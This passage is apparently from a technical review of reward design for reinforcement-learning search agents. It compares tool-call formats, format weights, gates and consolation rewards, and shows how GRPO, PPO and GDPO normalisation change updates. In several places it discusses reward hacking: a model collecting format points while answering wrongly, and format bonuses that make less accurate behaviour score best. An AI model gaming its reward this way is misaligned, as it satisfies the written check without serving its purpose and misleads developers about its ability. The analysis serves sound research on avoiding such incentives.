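In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared the two formats by training Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each. The native calls used Hermes, a JSON format that matches these models' earlier training, and the other format used Search-R1's tags. They trained with Search-R1's outcome-only reward and with three methods (GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO) that are designed to also assign credit to individual steps.

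| Training method | Qwen3-8B, native | Qwen3-8B, tags | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, native | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tags | Qwen2.5-7B-Base, tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 49.49 | 42.40 | 45.20 | 39.60 | 45.52 |
| GiGPO | 47.23 | 45.44 | 44.58 | 41.21 | 43.54 |
| IGPO | 49.12 | 42.87 | 33.77 | 38.13 | 29.70 |
| Tree-GRPO | 44.63 | 44.87 | 41.81 | 41.26 | 40.53 |

*Average exact match over five test sets, in per cent.*

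With outcome-only training, Qwen3-8B scored 7.1 points higher with native calls than with tags, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 5.6 points higher. Native calls did better in six of the eight comparisons, and their average advantage across all eight was 2.5 points. The call format also changed the ranking of the four training methods. On Qwen3-8B, outcome-only training came first with native calls and last with tags. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep the call format the same when they compare training methods.

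Zhao and colleagues tried three ways of applying the native format to the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, but it could not reliably produce JSON, and training failed completely. A format reward might not have prevented this, because a pass-or-fail reward for readable calls has little to reinforce when the model hardly ever writes one.

With the simpler tags, the same base model reached 45.52, higher than either of the other models with tags and about level with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using native calls. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training a base model directly gives better results than training an instruct model if the format is simple enough. This is true of outcome-only training with tags. With GiGPO and Tree-GRPO, however, the base model scored lower than Qwen3-8B in the same format, and none of its results came close to Qwen3-8B's best.

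Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage of native calls to the models' earlier training. The base model's failure fits this explanation, because JSON itself gave it no advantage. But the two setups also use different prompts, so the experiment does not isolate familiarity with the call format. A comparison outside search suggests that notation makes some difference in multi-turn tasks. In *TIER* (2026), function calls written in JSON scored 68.92 overall, against 66.06 for calls in tag-based XML. Most of that gap came from multi-turn tasks, where the scores were 39.12 and 31.37. But models have often seen many more JSON calls than XML calls, so familiarity could also explain this result.

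Systems that use native calls still need the other format checks. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) uses JSON calls for searches and tags for the thinking and the final answer. A JSON parser can check whether a search call is readable, but the scoring program still has to find the answer, and any rule that the model must think first needs a separate check. Jin and colleagues' checker would reject this mixed layout because it doesn't recognise tool-call tags and would treat each call as stray text.

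An instruct model that already writes valid tool calls may not need a format reward. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to search through tool calls. Their baseline's only reward was F1 on the final answer, and it averaged 51.25% F1 over seven test sets. This shows that such a model can be trained without a format reward, but they did not train a version with one, so we can't tell from their result whether it would have helped.

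## Combining the checks into one score

A program can check whether a rollout's answer is right, whether an answer can be extracted at all, whether the layout is valid, and whether a search returned the evidence. The training algorithm needs one number for each rollout, so the developer has to decide how much each check counts. The best and worst rollouts are easy to pick, but developers disagree about how to score a right answer in a broken layout and a wrong answer in a valid one.

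### Tiered rewards

In their May 2025 study, Jin and colleagues assign a score to each of the four combinations:

| | Valid layout | Invalid layout |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 − λ_f |
| Wrong answer | λ_f | 0 |

"Right" means an exact match, and "valid" means the rollout passes the format checker. The format weight, λ_f, was 0.2 for the 3- and 14-billion-parameter models and 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model therefore received a reward of 0.6 for a right answer in an invalid format and 0.4 for a wrong answer in a valid one.

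With each bracket again counting as 1 or 0, these four cases are the same as a weighted average of the two checks:

r = (1 − λ_f) × [right] + λ_f × [valid]

A valid layout therefore adds λ_f to the score and a right answer adds 1 − λ_f, each regardless of the other. DeepSeek-R1's reward added accuracy and format with equal weight, which is equivalent to setting λ_f = 0.5 and doubling the score.

A right answer in a broken layout outranks a wrong answer in a valid layout only if

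1 − λ_f > λ_f, that is, λ_f < 0.5

At a format weight of 0.5, a wrong answer in perfect tags and a right answer with one unclosed tag earn the same score. Jin and colleagues' main settings are both below 0.5, but they also tried weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and accuracy fell when the weight was too large. At 0.8, the wrong answer earns 0.8 and the right answer earns 0.2.

Even at 0.8, a right answer in a valid layout scores highest, so a model that can produce both would lower its score by getting the answer wrong. The order of the two middle cases, a right answer in an invalid layout and a wrong answer in a valid one, matters when a model can't yet do both and has to get worse at one to improve at the other.

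#### Credit for finding the evidence

Jin and colleagues also tested a version with a retrieval bonus, λ_r, for rollouts whose search results contain the reference answer although the final answer is wrong. The program looks for the answer as a string in the retrieved passages. It adds the bonus only if the layout is valid, so a wrong answer can now score λ_f + λ_r. The ordering condition becomes slightly stricter:

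1 − λ_f > λ_f + λ_r, that is, λ_f < (1 − λ_r) / 2

With their λ_r of 0.1, the limit is 0.45.

Right answers get no retrieval bonus, because the bonus is meant to give the model some credit when its answer is wrong. An awkward side effect is that answering correctly adds less reward once the model has retrieved a passage containing the answer. With λ_f = 0.4 and a valid layout, a right answer normally earns 0.6 more than a wrong one. After such a retrieval it earns only 0.5 more, because a wrong answer would then receive the 0.1 bonus.

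Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, used a six-level reward in a study of how search training affects the safety of instruct models:

| Answer | Tags | Reference answer in the search results | Reward | In Jin and colleagues' terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | valid | – | 1.0 | 1 |
| Right | invalid | – | 0.8 | 1 − λ_f |
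| Wrong | valid | yes | 0.3 | λ_f + λ_r |
| Wrong | valid | no | 0.2 | λ_f |
| Wrong | invalid | – | 0.1 | 0, plus a floor of 0.1 |
| None found | invalid | – | 0.0 | 0 |

This reward is Jin and colleagues' retrieval version with λ_f = 0.2 and λ_r = 0.1, plus one new level: a wrong answer in an invalid layout earns 0.1 if the program can extract it. This floor rewards parseability separately from validity. It also makes submitting any answer worth 0.1 more than submitting none, the same difference as Xu and colleagues' penalty for missing answers. Yang and colleagues mention only exact match and format in their main text, and describe the credit for retrieval only in the appendix.

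The same levels without the retrieval bonus appear in a single formula in Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CAS*, a method for making search agents more reliable. With their scaling factor written as λ_f, it is:

r = [right] − λ_f × [right] × [invalid] + λ_f × [wrong] × ([valid] + ½ × [answer found] × [invalid])

Zhu and colleagues set the factor to 0.2, which gives rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. They say the deduction for a right answer in a bad format is meant to prevent reward hacking, where a model earns reward by satisfying the written check without serving its purpose. The deduction discourages careless formatting, but a model could still earn 0.2 for good formatting without trying to answer correctly.

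### Weighted sums with more parts

Since the four-case reward is a weighted average, a developer can extend it by adding terms. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MMSearch-R1*, trained a model to answer questions about images, with a search tool for images and another for text. They wanted it to search only when necessary:

r = (1 − α) × [right] × search penalty + α × [valid]

The weight α is 0.1. The search penalty, a factor between 0 and 1 that applies only when the model searched, is also 0.1. This could mean multiplying the accuracy score by 0.1 or cutting it by a tenth, to 0.9 of its value.

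| Rollout | Factor of 0.1 | Cut of a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Right without searching, valid | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right after searching, valid | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Right after searching, invalid | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Wrong, valid | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first column uses the formula as printed. In that column, a right answer that needed a search and has a format error scores slightly below a wrong answer in good format, even though the format weight is only 0.1. Searching would be worthwhile only if it made a right answer more than ten times as likely. If searching instead reduced the reward for a right answer by a tenth, it would only have to make a right answer about 1.1 times as likely.

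The trained model's behaviour doesn't show which reading is correct. Wu and colleagues report that it made over 30% fewer searches than a fixed pipeline that always searches, so it still searched a lot. But about 3,400 of its 5,000 training questions required a search, and searching on those increases the reward under either reading.

*R-Search* uses a plain sum with a larger range. The model has to write down the evidence it found before it answers, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Search*, score that evidence by giving it to a second language model and checking whether this model can answer the question from it:

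r = F1 of the answer + F1 of the second model's answer + 0.2 × [one answer block] + 0.2 × [searched] × [one evidence block]

The maximum score is 2.4, so the 0.4 for format is a sixth of the total. Format alone can't make a wrong answer score higher than a right one here, but format and evidence together can. A right answer from memory, with no evidence block, scores 1.2, while a response with good evidence but no correct words in its answer can score 1.4. This fits the developers' aim of discouraging lucky answers, but the highest-scoring of several rollouts doesn't always have the right answer.

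For research reports, *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) puts a rubric score where the exact match would be:

r = 0.7 × rubric + 0.1 × citations + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × search

The format term adds 0.5 for an answer block, 0.3 for a citation and 0.2 for a tool call. After weighting, omitting the answer block directly lowers the combined score by only 0.05, though it would presumably also ruin the rubric score. The format term's weight is one seventh of the rubric's.

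### Consolation rewards, penalties and gates

Some developers treat right and wrong answers differently when they score the layout. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, pay for format only when the answer has earned nothing:

- r = F1, if F1 is above 0
- r = 0.1, if F1 is 0 and the format is correct
- r = 0, if F1 is 0 and the format is incorrect

Jayadas and colleagues' F1 reward, which has a floor of 0.1, follows the same pattern. Wan and colleagues call a small reward for a wrong answer "widely used". They tested one that applies when a rollout ends with an answer that the judge rejects. Their system stops at any malformed turn, so a rollout that reaches an answer has already followed the format.

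Chen and colleagues' rule has a small flaw: a long answer that shares only one word with the reference can have an F1 below the 0.1 floor. If the reference is "McComb, Mississippi" and the model writes twenty words that include "Mississippi" but not "McComb", the F1 is 2/22, or 0.09. With no matching words and a correct format, the model would have received a slightly higher reward. Taking the larger of the F1 and the floor would fix this.

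*DeepResearcher* (2025), which trains an agent on the live web, penalises bad format instead of rewarding good format. A rollout with missing tags or structural errors scores −1, and any other rollout scores its F1. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) does the same but uses exact match instead of F1. *SIGHT* (2026) gives −1 or −0.5 for a format violation. If the format is valid, the score combines F1, a bonus of 0.1 for searching, and 0.2 if the evidence the model extracted contains the reference answer.

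A strict gate gives a badly formatted rollout zero and pays nothing for format by itself:

r = [right] × [valid]

*Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (2025) multiplies the format check by exact match, on the grounds that its model had already learned the format from supervised fine-tuning. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* uses F1 instead of exact match. *StepSearch* (2025) also makes format a hard constraint, and its format requires at least one round of thinking and searching. An agent that answered correctly from memory would break this format, so the constraint affects whether the model searches as well as how it lays out its output.

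Some schemes use a format gate and also reward the model for passing it. *OThink-SRR1* (2026) gives a badly formatted rollout zero and a well-formatted one a base reward for any valid attempt. It adds bonuses if the last retrieved document contains the reference answer and if the model's refined version of that document does too. A wrong answer in valid format therefore scores more than one in bad format, as in Jin and colleagues' scheme.

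*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in reinforcement learning, recommends a gate that gives no reward for format alone. It describes a model that learned to collect format points while getting the problems wrong. To prevent this, the guide recommends multiplying the correctness score by the format check instead of adding the two, so that wrong answers score badly whatever their layout. This removes the incentive to produce format alone, but also the direct help with format that Jin and colleagues wanted to give base models. Such a gate therefore suits a model that already follows the format, as in *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research*, better than one that is still learning it.

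### Six rollouts under four rewards

Suppose a model makes six attempts at the earlier question about the singer behind the fragrance Curious, with "McComb, Mississippi" as the reference answer.

- **McComb, valid:** the model gives the right answer in a valid layout.
- **McComb, broken:** the model gives the right answer but leaves a think block unclosed.
- **Kentwood:** the model retrieves a passage that says Britney Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi, and grew up in Kentwood, Louisiana. It answers "Kentwood, Louisiana" in a valid layout.
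- **Houston:** the model assumes that the singer is Beyoncé, searches for her birthplace, and answers "Houston, Texas" in a valid layout.
- **Jackson, broken:** the model answers "Jackson, Mississippi" and leaves a think block unclosed.
- **No answer:** the model runs out of actions.

Every reward in the table uses the same judgment of which layouts are valid, although the original systems use different checkers. The program can extract an answer from every rollout except the last.

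| Rollout | Yang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | *DeepResearcher* | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McComb, valid | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| McComb, broken | 0.8 | 1.0 | −1 | 0 |
| Kentwood | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Houston | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Jackson, broken | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| No answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1 | 0 |

The rewards differ most in how they rank the right answer in the broken layout, whose only fault is one missing tag. It ties for first under Chen and colleagues' reward and comes second under Yang and colleagues'. Under *DeepResearcher*'s reward, it ties for last with the rollout that has no answer, below the answer about the wrong singer.

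The Jackson rollout also changes rank. Chen and colleagues' reward ranks it above the Kentwood and Houston rollouts because its answer shares the word "Mississippi" with the correct answer, and their format rule no longer applies once F1 is above zero. Yang and colleagues' reward uses exact match and ranks Jackson below both because of its broken layout.

The rewards also differ in how many distinct scores they produce. Yang and colleagues' reward gives the six rollouts six different scores, Chen and colleagues' gives them four, *DeepResearcher*'s three, and the strict gate two. More levels let the training algorithm compare rollouts even when none is right, but each extra level requires a judgment about what counts as progress. Kentwood scores higher than Houston under Yang and colleagues' reward because its search worked, even though the model then misread the passage. The algorithm also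 affects how large these gaps become in an update, since GRPO rescales the scores within each group.

### What a valid layout is worth

The difference between two otherwise identical rollouts, one valid and one invalid, shows how each reward treats format.

| Reward | Gain from valid layout, right answer | Gain from valid layout, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, λ_f = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
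| Yang and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.1, or 0.2 if the search found the answer |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0 | 0.1 |
| *DeepResearcher* | 2 | 1 |
| Strict gate | 1 | 0 |

*The wrong answer shares no words with the reference, and the program can extract it from both rollouts.*

In the rewards used by Jin and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, a valid format earns the same amount whether the answer is right or wrong. This makes sense if people or other programs need to read the transcript, or if practice with the format on failed questions will help the model on later ones. Jin and colleagues' concern with executable queries is a version of the second reason.

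Chen and colleagues' reward uses format only to distinguish between answers that would otherwise all score zero. A correct answer needs no separate format check, on the assumption that its layout was good enough for the program to extract it. A model that answers correctly can therefore skip its think tags without losing reward, which may not matter to a developer who only wants accurate answers.

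The strict gate gives a reward only when the answer is right and the layout is valid. This is reasonable for the parts of the format that the system needs, such as an answer that the program can find, but harder to justify for the rest, such as the think tags.

*DeepResearcher*'s penalty looks like a stricter gate, but it also pays for format. Adding 1 to every score and dividing by 2 doesn't change which behaviour has the highest expected score, and it puts the reward on a scale from 0 to 1:

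- bad format: 0
- wrong answer in good format: 0.5
- right answer in good format: 1

On this scale, a wrong answer in the correct format gets half marks. Lowering the score for bad format from zero to −1 therefore gives the model a strong incentive to learn the format even on questions it can't answer. It also rewards format alone, which *What Broke & Why* warns against. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* says a badly formatted response receives "no credit", but its formula gives −1, which creates a different incentive.

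### How a bonus can change the best behaviour

The condition λ_f < 0.5 compares two finished rollouts. But during training, a model learns habits that produce a mixture of rollouts, and a format bonus can change which habit scores best on average even when λ_f is far below 0.5.

Take a model that can search in two ways. Long searches give the right answer 40% of the time, but the model makes more formatting mistakes and only half of its rollouts are valid. Short searches give the right answer 30% of the time and are always valid. Suppose also that formatting mistakes are equally common in right and wrong rollouts, that answers are either fully right or share no words with the reference, and that there is no retrieval credit. The expected scores are:

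| Reward | Long searches | Short searches |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | **0.40** | 0.30 |
| Jin and colleagues, λ_f = 0.2 | 0.42 | **0.44** |
| Jin and colleagues, λ_f = 0.4 | 0.44 | **0.58** |
| Yang and colleagues | **0.45** | 0.44 |
| Chen and colleagues | **0.43** | 0.37 |
| *DeepResearcher* | −0.30 | **0.30** |
| Strict gate | 0.20 | **0.30** |

With an outcome reward alone, the model should search longer. A format weight of 0.2 is enough to make short searches score higher, even though they are less accurate. Yang and colleagues' floor narrowly restores the original order because it reduces the loss when a rollout is both wrong and badly formatted. Chen and colleagues' reward keeps the original order because a right answer loses no reward for bad formatting. The strict gate favours short searches even though it gives no reward for format alone, so a gate doesn't prevent this problem.

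For Jin and colleagues' reward, the trade-off follows a simple rule. A habit that is more accurate but less often valid scores better only if

gain in accuracy > λ_f / (1 − λ_f) × loss in validity

A one-percentage-point gain in validity adds as much to the score as a gain of λ_f / (1 − λ_f) percentage points in accuracy. This ratio is 0.25 at λ_f = 0.2, 0.67 at 0.4, 1.5 at 0.6 and 4 at 0.8. Above λ_f = 0.5, a percentage point of validity adds more to the score than a percentage point of accuracy, but the shift is gradual.

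Longer searches give a model more chances to break the format. If it does so in 5% of its turns, 90% of its two-turn rollouts are valid, compared with 81% of its four-turn rollouts. To make up for the lower format reward, the two extra turns must raise accuracy by about 2 percentage points at λ_f = 0.2, 6 points at 0.4 and 35 points at 0.8. Once the model has mastered the format, long searches no longer reduce its format reward, but by then it may have stopped trying them.

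#### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers call extra rewards that guide a learner towards its goal reward shaping, and they have known for a long time that it can go wrong. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures to the form of the extra reward, and identified a form that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The developer gives every state a number, called its potential Φ, and adds this reward when the learner moves from state s to state s′:

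F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. For a search agent, a state is the transcript so far, and γ can be 1 because the score comes at the end. The extra rewards over a whole rollout then add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

All the terms in between cancel. Every rollout for a question starts from the same prompt, so Φ(s₀) is the same for all of them. If the developer also gives every finished rollout the same potential, the total is the same however the model behaves, so it can't change which behaviour is best.

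A format reward could take this form, with a potential of 0.2 while the transcript is valid and 0 after the first mistake or at the end. The model then loses 0.2 at its first mistake, or when it finishes if it makes none. The total is −0.2 either way, but an immediate penalty marks where the mistake happened. This can help PPO, which gives each token its own advantage. It does nothing for GRPO with one score per rollout, because adding the same amount to every score in a group leaves the advantages unchanged.

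The format bonuses in search training aren't potential-based. They add λ_f to some finished rollouts and nothing to others, so the total added depends on what the model did. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that any addition that isn't potential-based, apart from rescaling the reward, may make a worse policy optimal unless the developer knows more about the task. But if the most accurate way to search is also the most often correctly formatted, it stays optimal with a format bonus.

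A format bonus avoids one common problem because the model receives it only once per attempt. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a bonus at every step can favour longer attempts, since the model can keep collecting it. A one-time bonus can't accumulate, but the paper notes that it can still change which attempts training favours.

*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) applies potential-based shaping to search agents. It rewards each segment of reasoning and searching by how much the segment raises the probability that a separate teacher model gives to the correct answer. A search that finds the evidence is rewarded immediately, and a segment that lowers that probability is penalised. Jin and colleagues' retrieval bonus also rewards useful searches, but only in rollouts that end with a wrong answer, so it narrows the reward gap between right and wrong answers. *TIPS*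 describes its shaping as policy-invariant, meaning that it leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

This guarantee covers only the best possible behaviour, not what a model learns in a few hundred training steps. It also means that if a right answer earns the same reward in a broken layout as in a valid one, potential-based shaping can't make the valid layout the better choice. A developer who wants complete think tags as well as right answers, as DeepSeek did so that people could read the reasoning, has to use a reward that changes which behaviour is best.

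## How the training algorithm turns scores into updates

Raising the format weight from 0.02 to 0.2 looks like making format ten times as important. Under GRPO it often changes nothing, because the update depends on the advantage and not on the score itself:

A = (r − mean) / std

The examples below use groups of five rollouts, Jin and colleagues' four-case reward, and the population standard deviation, which averages the squared differences over all five scores. Some systems, including Huang and colleagues', use the sample standard deviation instead, which makes every advantage about 11% smaller but doesn't change the signs or the order.

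### When every answer is wrong

If all five answers are wrong but two rollouts have a valid layout, the scores at λ_f = 0.2 are 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0.

- The mean is 0.4 / 5 = 0.08.
- The variance is (2 × 0.12² + 3 × 0.08²) / 5 = 0.0096, so the standard deviation is 0.098.
- The valid rollouts get 0.12 / 0.098 = **+1.22**.
- The invalid rollouts get −0.08 / 0.098 = **−0.82**.

With a bonus of 0.02, the differences from the mean and the standard deviation both shrink by a factor of ten, so the advantages are still +1.22 and −0.82. If p is the share of valid rollouts in an all-wrong group, the general result is:

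- valid: A = √((1 − p) / p)
- invalid: A = −√(p / (1 − p))

The format weight does not appear in either formula. Under a pure outcome reward, a group with two right and three wrong answers would get the same values, +1.22 for each right answer and −0.82 for each wrong one. Training therefore pushes the model towards valid tags around wrong answers as strongly as it would push it towards right answers.

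This applies to any reward that separates valid from invalid layouts among wrong answers. Chen and colleagues' consolation reward of 0.1 and *DeepResearcher*'s one-point penalty give the same advantages in this group. A strict gate gives all five rollouts zero, so there is no update. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero (10⁻⁶ for Huang and colleagues), but the constant would matter only if the bonus were almost that small.

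Groups in which every attempt is wrong are common when questions are hard. If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, five independent attempts all fail 33% of the time, and at a 5% chance this rises to 77%. A format bonus therefore has the most influence early in training and on the hardest questions.

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same cancellation for a method that scores answers by whether they agree with the majority. When all answers in a group agree, the weight of any additional reward approximately cancels. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines the problem in agents that take many steps and rarely succeed. In groups where every attempt fails, a tiny extra reward can account for most of the variation in scores, and dividing by the standard deviation amplifies that reward.

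### When some answers are right

The format weight matters again once a group contains both right and wrong answers. Suppose one rollout is right and valid, two are wrong and valid, and two are wrong and invalid. At λ_f = 0.2 they score 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0.

| λ_f | Right, valid | Wrong, valid | Wrong, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.02 | +2.00 | −0.47 | −0.53 |
| 0.2 | +1.94 | −0.22 | −0.75 |
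| 0.4 | +1.75 | +0.11 | −0.98 |

The right answer in this group accounts for most of the variation in reward, so a small format bonus has little effect on the advantages. At λ_f = 0.2, the advantages of correctly and incorrectly formatted wrong answers differ by 0.54, compared with 2.04 in the all-wrong group.

The last row is more worrying because GRPO would make the wrong answers in valid tags more likely, even though the group contains a right answer. The row uses λ_f = 0.4, the weight Jin and colleagues used for their 7-billion-parameter model. GRPO has this effect in this group whenever λ_f is above one third, because a score of λ_f is then higher than the group's average.

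In another group, the only right answer has a formatting mistake and scores 1 − λ_f, while four wrong answers in valid layouts score λ_f each.

| λ_f | Scores | Right, invalid | Wrong, valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | −2.0 | +0.5 |

At λ_f = 0.6, the update makes the only right answer less likely and all four wrong answers more likely. The expected scores in the last section changed gradually as λ_f increased, but here the right answer's advantage jumps from +2.0 to −2.0 as λ_f passes 0.5. For this group, a weight of 0.49 has the same effect as 0.2, and 0.51 has the same effect as 0.8.

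### One advantage for every token

Because every token in a rollout shares one advantage under GRPO, a formatting mistake at the end also affects the queries before it.

Suppose that all five rollouts correctly answer the question about the singer behind the fragrance Curious, but one leaves its last think block unclosed. At λ_f = 0.2, the scores are 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The rollout with the missing tag gets an advantage of −2.0, the lowest possible in a group of five, and the others get +0.5. A wrong answer in a valid layout would have scored 0.2 in its place but got the same advantage, so GRPO penalises a missing tag as much as a wrong answer when the rest of the group is perfect.

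The advantage of −2.0 also applies to the query that found McComb. If all five rollouts began with the same query, the four advantages of +0.5 would offset it, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. They cancel exactly only if the implementation weights the shared tokens equally, and many versions of GRPO instead divide each rollout's contribution by its length. If a good query appears only in the rollout with the mistake, no positive advantage from another rollout offsets the penalty.

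Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often GRPO penalises useful searches. They counted a search as probably correct if every document it returned also appeared in a successful rollout for the same question. By this measure, 43.97% of the penalised search steps of a 7-billion-parameter model were probably correct. The researchers checked 100 such steps and judged 89% to be helpful, so the measure is imperfect but reasonable. Their reward has a strict format gate, so the figure includes rollouts that failed on format as well as those with wrong answers, and it doesn't show how many good searches GRPO penalised for format alone.

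#### PPO's learned estimate

In PPO's simplest form, a token's advantage is the final score minus the critic's prediction at that point.

In the all-wrong group, a well-trained critic would predict a reward of about 0.08 at the start, so the valid rollouts would get an advantage of +0.12 and the invalid ones −0.08. With a bonus of 0.02, these advantages would shrink to +0.012 and −0.008. Common PPO implementations also rescale advantages, but they do so across a whole batch of questions, so a small bonus remains small relative to the difference between right and wrong answers elsewhere in the batch.

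For the right answer with the missing tag, the critic would predict about 0.96 at the start, and the first tokens would get −0.16. For a wrong answer in a valid layout, they would get −0.76. PPO still penalises the early queries for the later mistake, but much less than for a wrong answer. Other PPO settings rely more on how the critic's prediction changes from one token to the next, and can confine most of the penalty to the mistake if the critic has learned to detect it.

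### Dropping the division

The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a version of this, called Dr. GRPO, for a different reason. Dividing by the standard deviation gives some questions more weight than others, depending on how much their scores vary. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) relates Dr. GRPO to a third method, DAPO, which discards groups whose standard deviation is zero. If DAPO used the total score, it would keep an all-wrong group with mixed formatting, because the format bonus makes the scores differ.

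Without the division, a bonus of 0.02 has a tenth of the effect of a bonus of 0.2, even in a group where every answer is wrong. Removing the division doesn't change the sign of any advantage, so at λ_f = 0.6 the right answer in the broken layout still gets a negative advantage, −0.16 instead of −2.0.

Experiments disagree on whether it helps to remove GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* reports that the division alone made its extra rewards catastrophic rather than harmless. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite problem in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained to call tools. With ordinary GRPO, which includes the division, the model used the correct format 76.33% of the time. Without the division, it never used the correct format in any of five runs, although its tool calls were almost as accurate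 (29.26% against 30.18%).

Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to unstable training, but the scale of the rewards suggests another explanation. Their correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, while their format reward ranged only from 0 to 1. The model produced the correct format 4.74% of the time before training, so the format reward was small and rare. Dividing by the standard deviation would have amplified it in groups where the correctness scores were similar. If this explanation is right, the two results are consistent. The division would strengthen small rewards in both cases, and its effect would depend on whether those rewards distract the model or teach it something it needs.

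### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues' own remedy, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), calculates an advantage for each reward before combining them:

A = w₁ × (r₁ − mean₁) / std₁ + w₂ × (r₂ − mean₂) / std₂

For a search agent, r₁ could be the correctness reward and r₂ the format reward, with weights w₁ and w₂. A final step rescales the results across the batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

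Liu and colleagues proposed GDPO because GRPO loses information when it adds rewards together before normalizing them. Suppose two rollouts are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, and one rollout fails both checks. GRPO gives the other rollout the same advantage whether it passes one check or both, while GDPO gives it twice as much for passing both as for passing one.

The table applies all three methods to the earlier groups, with λ_f = 0.2 and, for GDPO, weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for format.

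| Group | Rollout | GRPO | No division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong, two valid | Valid | +1.22 | +0.12 | +0.24 |
| | Invalid | −0.82 | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| One right but invalid, four wrong but valid | Right | +2.00 | +0.48 | +1.20 |
| | Wrong | −0.50 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| One right and valid, two wrong and valid, two wrong and invalid | Right | +1.94 | +0.72 | +1.76 |
| | Wrong, valid | −0.22 | −0.08 | −0.24 |
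| | Wrong, invalid | −0.75 | −0.28 | −0.64 |
| All right, one invalid | Valid | +0.50 | +0.04 | +0.10 |
| | Invalid | −2.00 | −0.16 | −0.40 |

*GDPO values are before the batch-wide rescaling.*

GDPO still updates the model on format when every answer is wrong, but the format weight now controls the strength of that update. The sudden jump at 0.5 also disappears. The right answer in the broken layout gets 2 × (1 − 2λ_f), which falls steadily from +1.2 at λ_f = 0.2 to −0.4 at 0.6, so a format weight above 0.5 is still a mistake but a less serious one.

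Liu and colleagues found that GDPO improved both accuracy and format in their tool-calling experiments. They trained each model for 100 steps with four rollouts per question and averaged the results over five runs.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.88% | 30.18% | 32.81% |
| | Correct format | 4.74% | 76.33% | 80.66% |
| 3B | Accuracy | 31.90% | 39.20% | 40.87% |
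| | Correct format | 58.37% | 81.64% | 82.23% |

The gains were modest, and smaller for the larger model. These models called tools but did not search for evidence over several turns.

GDPO also doesn't guarantee that the weights will have the intended effect. In a mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers and for staying under a length limit, which was much easier to learn. Reducing the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often the model exceeded the limit, under either GRPO or GDPO. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on the AIME competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The same condition on a format reward would prevent groups with only wrong answers from training format alone, but a model early in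 training would then learn nothing from questions it can't answer.

#### Separate normalisation in search agents

*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a search agent with several rewards. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) tried a similar method on an agent with five reward components: F1, use of evidence, search cost, repetition and an action penalty. Verma made four attempts to normalise components separately, and all did worse than adding them into one score in which behaviour counted only if the answer was correct.

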